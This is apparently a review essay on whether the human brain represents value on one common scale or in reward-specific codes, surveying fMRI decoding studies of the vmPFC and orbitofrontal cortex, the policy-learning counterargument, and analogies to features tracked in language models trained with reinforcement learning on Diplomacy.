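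Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and take territory from one another, seems a natural place to look for features related to power. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks sparse-autoencoder features as language models learn the game from reward. About 60% of the features correlated positively with training progress. But a feature can become more active because the model plays longer games or writes more about a subject, without any change in the circuit that uses it. The models also trained on only one game, so even a conquest feature that grew steadily could be specific to Diplomacy.

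## Value signals in the human brain: one common code or several

People learn from rewards as different as food, money, praise and rest, and they have to choose between them. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by placing every option on a single scale of value, an idea called the common-currency hypothesis. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, describes this scale as one continuous dimension that represents how much options differ in value as well as their order. The brain would register, for example, how much better a sandwich is than a coffee.

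Rewarded heuristics may be shared across kinds of task or specific to each, and the same question applies to value signals and kinds of reward. A common code for value would be a shared representation, and a code that tracks only the value of food would be a context-specific copy. But a value signal reflects how good an option seems, which is different from a tendency to pursue it.

### Overlapping signals

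Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood supplying active tissue. A scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks a few millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. The studies focus on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eye sockets. The two regions overlap, and researchers draw the border between them in different places.

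In *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods* (2009), researchers scanned people as they made real purchases of snacks, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) tracked how much each person valued the items in all three categories. *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards* reports partly overlapping vmPFC activity when people expected juice or money, in a task that also included salty drinks and losses.

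In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) pooled earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, which pointed to a subregion of the vmPFC and OFC as the main site of a common scale. They had also found reward-specific signals in their own experiment a year earlier. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain, followed only the value of money, and activity around the hypothalamus followed only the value of food, while part of the vmPFC followed both. They proposed that the brain first computes value separately for each kind of reward and then combines the results. Another meta-analysis, described in *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, linked several regions to reward in general, but only the vmPFC to each individual type of reward.

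### Training on one category and testing on another

A voxel could contain some neurons that respond to the value of food and others that respond to the value of money, so overlap does not prove that the code is common. In a stricter test, researchers train a classifier on patterns of activity across many voxels to tell high-value from low-value items in one category, then test it on another category. Suppose a region had only two voxels. The table shows how much activity rises in each when an item is more valuable.

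| Arrangement | Rise for food | Rise for money | Average rise | Classifier trained on food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common code | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 for both | Also works on money |
| Separate codes | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 1 for both | Guesses on money |

The older method, which averages over neighbouring voxels, gives the same result in both rows.

In an experiment designed for this test, published in 2013, people bid up to €4 for an 80% chance of getting a snack, a sum of money or a "trinket" such as a book or DVD. The auction rules made it best to bid what the item was worth to them. The researchers analysed data from 13 participants, first subtracting the averaged value signal so that the classifier had to use the finer pattern.

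On the inner wall of the prefrontal cortex, classifiers trained on one category could decode value in another, in all six combinations of training and test category. Lower down, on the orbital surface, classifiers could decode the value of food in one area and the value of trinkets in another, further forward, but neither code generalised to other categories. The strongest point for trinkets was 14 millimetres directly below the strongest point of the general signal. The researchers found no code specific to money, perhaps because money gets its value from the other things it can buy. They saw the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from the 2009 purchases.

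The evidence for a general code is stronger than the evidence for category-specific codes. The researchers called a code category-specific if the classifier worked within a category but failed across categories, and with 13 people this test could easily miss a weak common signal. Orgad and colleagues' probes for wrong answers in language models had the same weakness.

In *Value signals in the prefrontal cortex predict individual preferences across reward categories*, people imagined the pleasure of snacks and of activities such as sport or going out for drinks. A classifier trained on either category also predicted preferences in the other, and classifiers could predict preferences across people.

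However, *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) points out that such studies used only rewards. A better reward is also more salient (it attracts more attention and causes more arousal), so the classifier may have decoded saliency instead of value. Studies can distinguish the two only when the options include bad outcomes, because a severe punishment is salient but has low value.

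### Learning from sounds and images

In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024) studied values that people learned during the experiment. Twenty participants chose repeatedly between two tones, two coloured checkerboards, or a tone and a checkerboard. The share of rewards assigned to each option varied, so participants had to keep learning. The researchers estimated each option's current value from the participant's recent rewards.

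Activity in the same part of the vmPFC tracked the value of both tones and images, while separate parts of the left OFC tracked one or the other. Only vmPFC activity allowed a classifier trained on one sense to predict value in the other. This experiment comes closest to training an agent in several contexts, because the two senses supplied different cues for the same reward.

The separation in the OFC was partial. The area for tones responded more strongly to the value of tones (0.57) than to the value of images (0.47), and the area for images responded more strongly to the value of images (0.60) than to the value of tones (0.50). The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither difference was significant alone. Each area seems to have responded more to one sense but also to the other, which is closer to partial overlap than to local copies.

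In a control task, participants followed instructions to keep or switch their choice, so past rewards no longer mattered. The sense-specific signals in the OFC disappeared, but overlapping activity in the vmPFC remained. Dang and colleagues infer that the vmPFC represents the final choice, whether or not value determined it. The apparent common code for value may therefore partly represent choice.

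### Which reward, as well as how much

To guide behaviour, a person has to know which reward to expect as well as how valuable it is. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* describes a 2015 experiment by Howard and colleagues. For each participant, they picked a sweet and a savoury food odour that the person found equally pleasant, and diluted both to make less pleasant versions. Participants then looked at symbols that predicted the odours. Activity patterns in the outer (lateral) part of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) differed between sweet and savoury, while patterns in the inner (medial) part followed pleasantness regardless of the odour.

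Klein-Flügge, Barron and colleagues, in *Segregated encoding of reward-identity and stimulus-reward associations in human orbitofrontal cortex*, found a similar result using a method that can detect differences within a voxel. Neurons usually respond less to something when it is repeated. If activity drops when two different cues in a row predict the same food, both cues probably activate some of the same neurons representing that food. The researchers found this kind of code for specific foods in the OFC after controlling for value.

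These specific expectations also seem to influence choices. Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, taught 30 hungry participants that certain symbols predicted one of two food odours they liked about equally. In a later game, participants saw two symbols and then chose where to forage for one of the odours. When both symbols predicted the same odour, participants tended to forage for it. When the symbols disagreed, activity in the lateral OFC before the choice tended to resemble the pattern for the odour they then chose. This resemblance was only marginal in one check that defined the region differently.

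Charbonneau and Rich (2026), in *Wanting this, not that*, compare the finding to a child who has just passed a favourite burger restaurant and doesn't want the food at home, however good it is. A brain can have a general value signal and still pursue particular things.

The brain might compare rewards without a common code. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* distinguishes a common scale from a common currency and describes an fMRI study in which a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand activated the orbitofrontal cortex over the same range. Separate codes with matching ranges would allow comparison, just as two thermometers with the same markings let someone compare the temperatures of two rooms.

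Most of these experiments fit a layout in which signals towards the outer and rear parts of the orbital surface depend on the kind of reward or on the sense that detects its cue, while signals nearer the midline and higher up the inner wall follow value across kinds of reward. This layout combines shared and specific codes, and it resembles Levy and Glimcher's proposal that separate valuations converge.

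The boundaries between regions with general and category-specific codes are less certain. The bidding experiment found its food and trinket codes in the medial OFC, where Howard and colleagues found a general one. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* (2019) compared choices that people made for themselves and for others. The only code that carried over between tasks was in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, above the vmPFC.

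### Value or learned preference

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not compute a common value by default. Anything that affects choice, such as attention or the vigour of a movement, will correlate with value as experimenters measure it. They also cite recordings from single neurons in monkeys. In an early study, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse, which suggests that their activity reflected how the available options ranked. Most orbitofrontal neurons show no relation to value, and many neurons in these regions have mixed selectivity.

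Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test based on addition. If neurons represent amounts of value, their response to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should resemble their response to one offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried this. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) offers some evidence for a value code. Monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. As they consumed more, the rewards lost value at different rates, and the responses of orbitofrontal neurons followed these changes. This meets one requirement for a code of subjective value, though not the addition test.

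Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain learns policies directly, as a policy gradient method does. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a learner may end up always choosing the third action. Its weights could then be 0, 0, 1 and 0, which are not enough to work out how much juice each action gave.

In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which option in one pair won more often and which option in another pair lost less often. Later, they tended to choose the better option from the losing pair over the worse option from the winning pair. This is a mistake on a common scale of value, but it makes sense if participants had learned "choose this one" or "avoid this one" within each context and carried that preference into a new choice.

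Sripada replies that policy gradient learning still relies on a common currency. The update depends on a total reward that adds up different kinds of benefit, such as nourishment and safety, even if that total isn't available at the moment of choice. This defends a common currency but does little to settle whether reinforcement strengthens one shared representation or many copies, since a learner could receive the same kind of reward signal in every context and still store a separate habit for each.

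The brain's learning signal may also reflect the kind of reward as well as its value. *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations* reports that the midbrain responded when an expected reward changed to a different kind of reward, in the same place that it responded to unexpected changes in value. Such signals could let the brain update its expectations about one reward without changing those about another.

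Direct evidence from dopamine neurons, which carry the learning signal, is limited. *Reward Bases*, a 2024 modelling paper, identifies only one published study that recorded single dopamine neurons while cues predicted different types of reward. The comparison of juice with food used 19 neurons from one monkey.

### What a scan cannot show

A classifier can work across categories even when different neurons respond to each. If neurons for food and neurons for money are mixed in the same proportions in every voxel, the two patterns will match. Shared neurons would not prove a common code either, because a population can keep two codes separate in different directions of its activity, as it can with conflicting tasks. Recordings from many single neurons could distinguish these cases, but the subjects would need to value several kinds of reward during the same recording.

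An fMRI signal in a region also does not show that the region causes a choice. Brain damage provides some evidence about causation. *Economic and social values in the brain* links dysfunction of the vmPFC to apathy, indecision and poor economic decisions. But a person who chooses badly after such damage may have lost either a common scale of value or some other ability needed to choose between goods.

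Scans of adults provide the least evidence about how learning produced these codes. Adult participants have spent decades eating, earning and spending, and have often traded one good for another. A general code in the vmPFC could be inborn, strengthened by reward from many sources, or learned through making trade-offs, and all three histories could produce the same scan. Dang and colleagues observed people while they learned, but the participants may already have had a general code for value, to which the new tones and images became linked.
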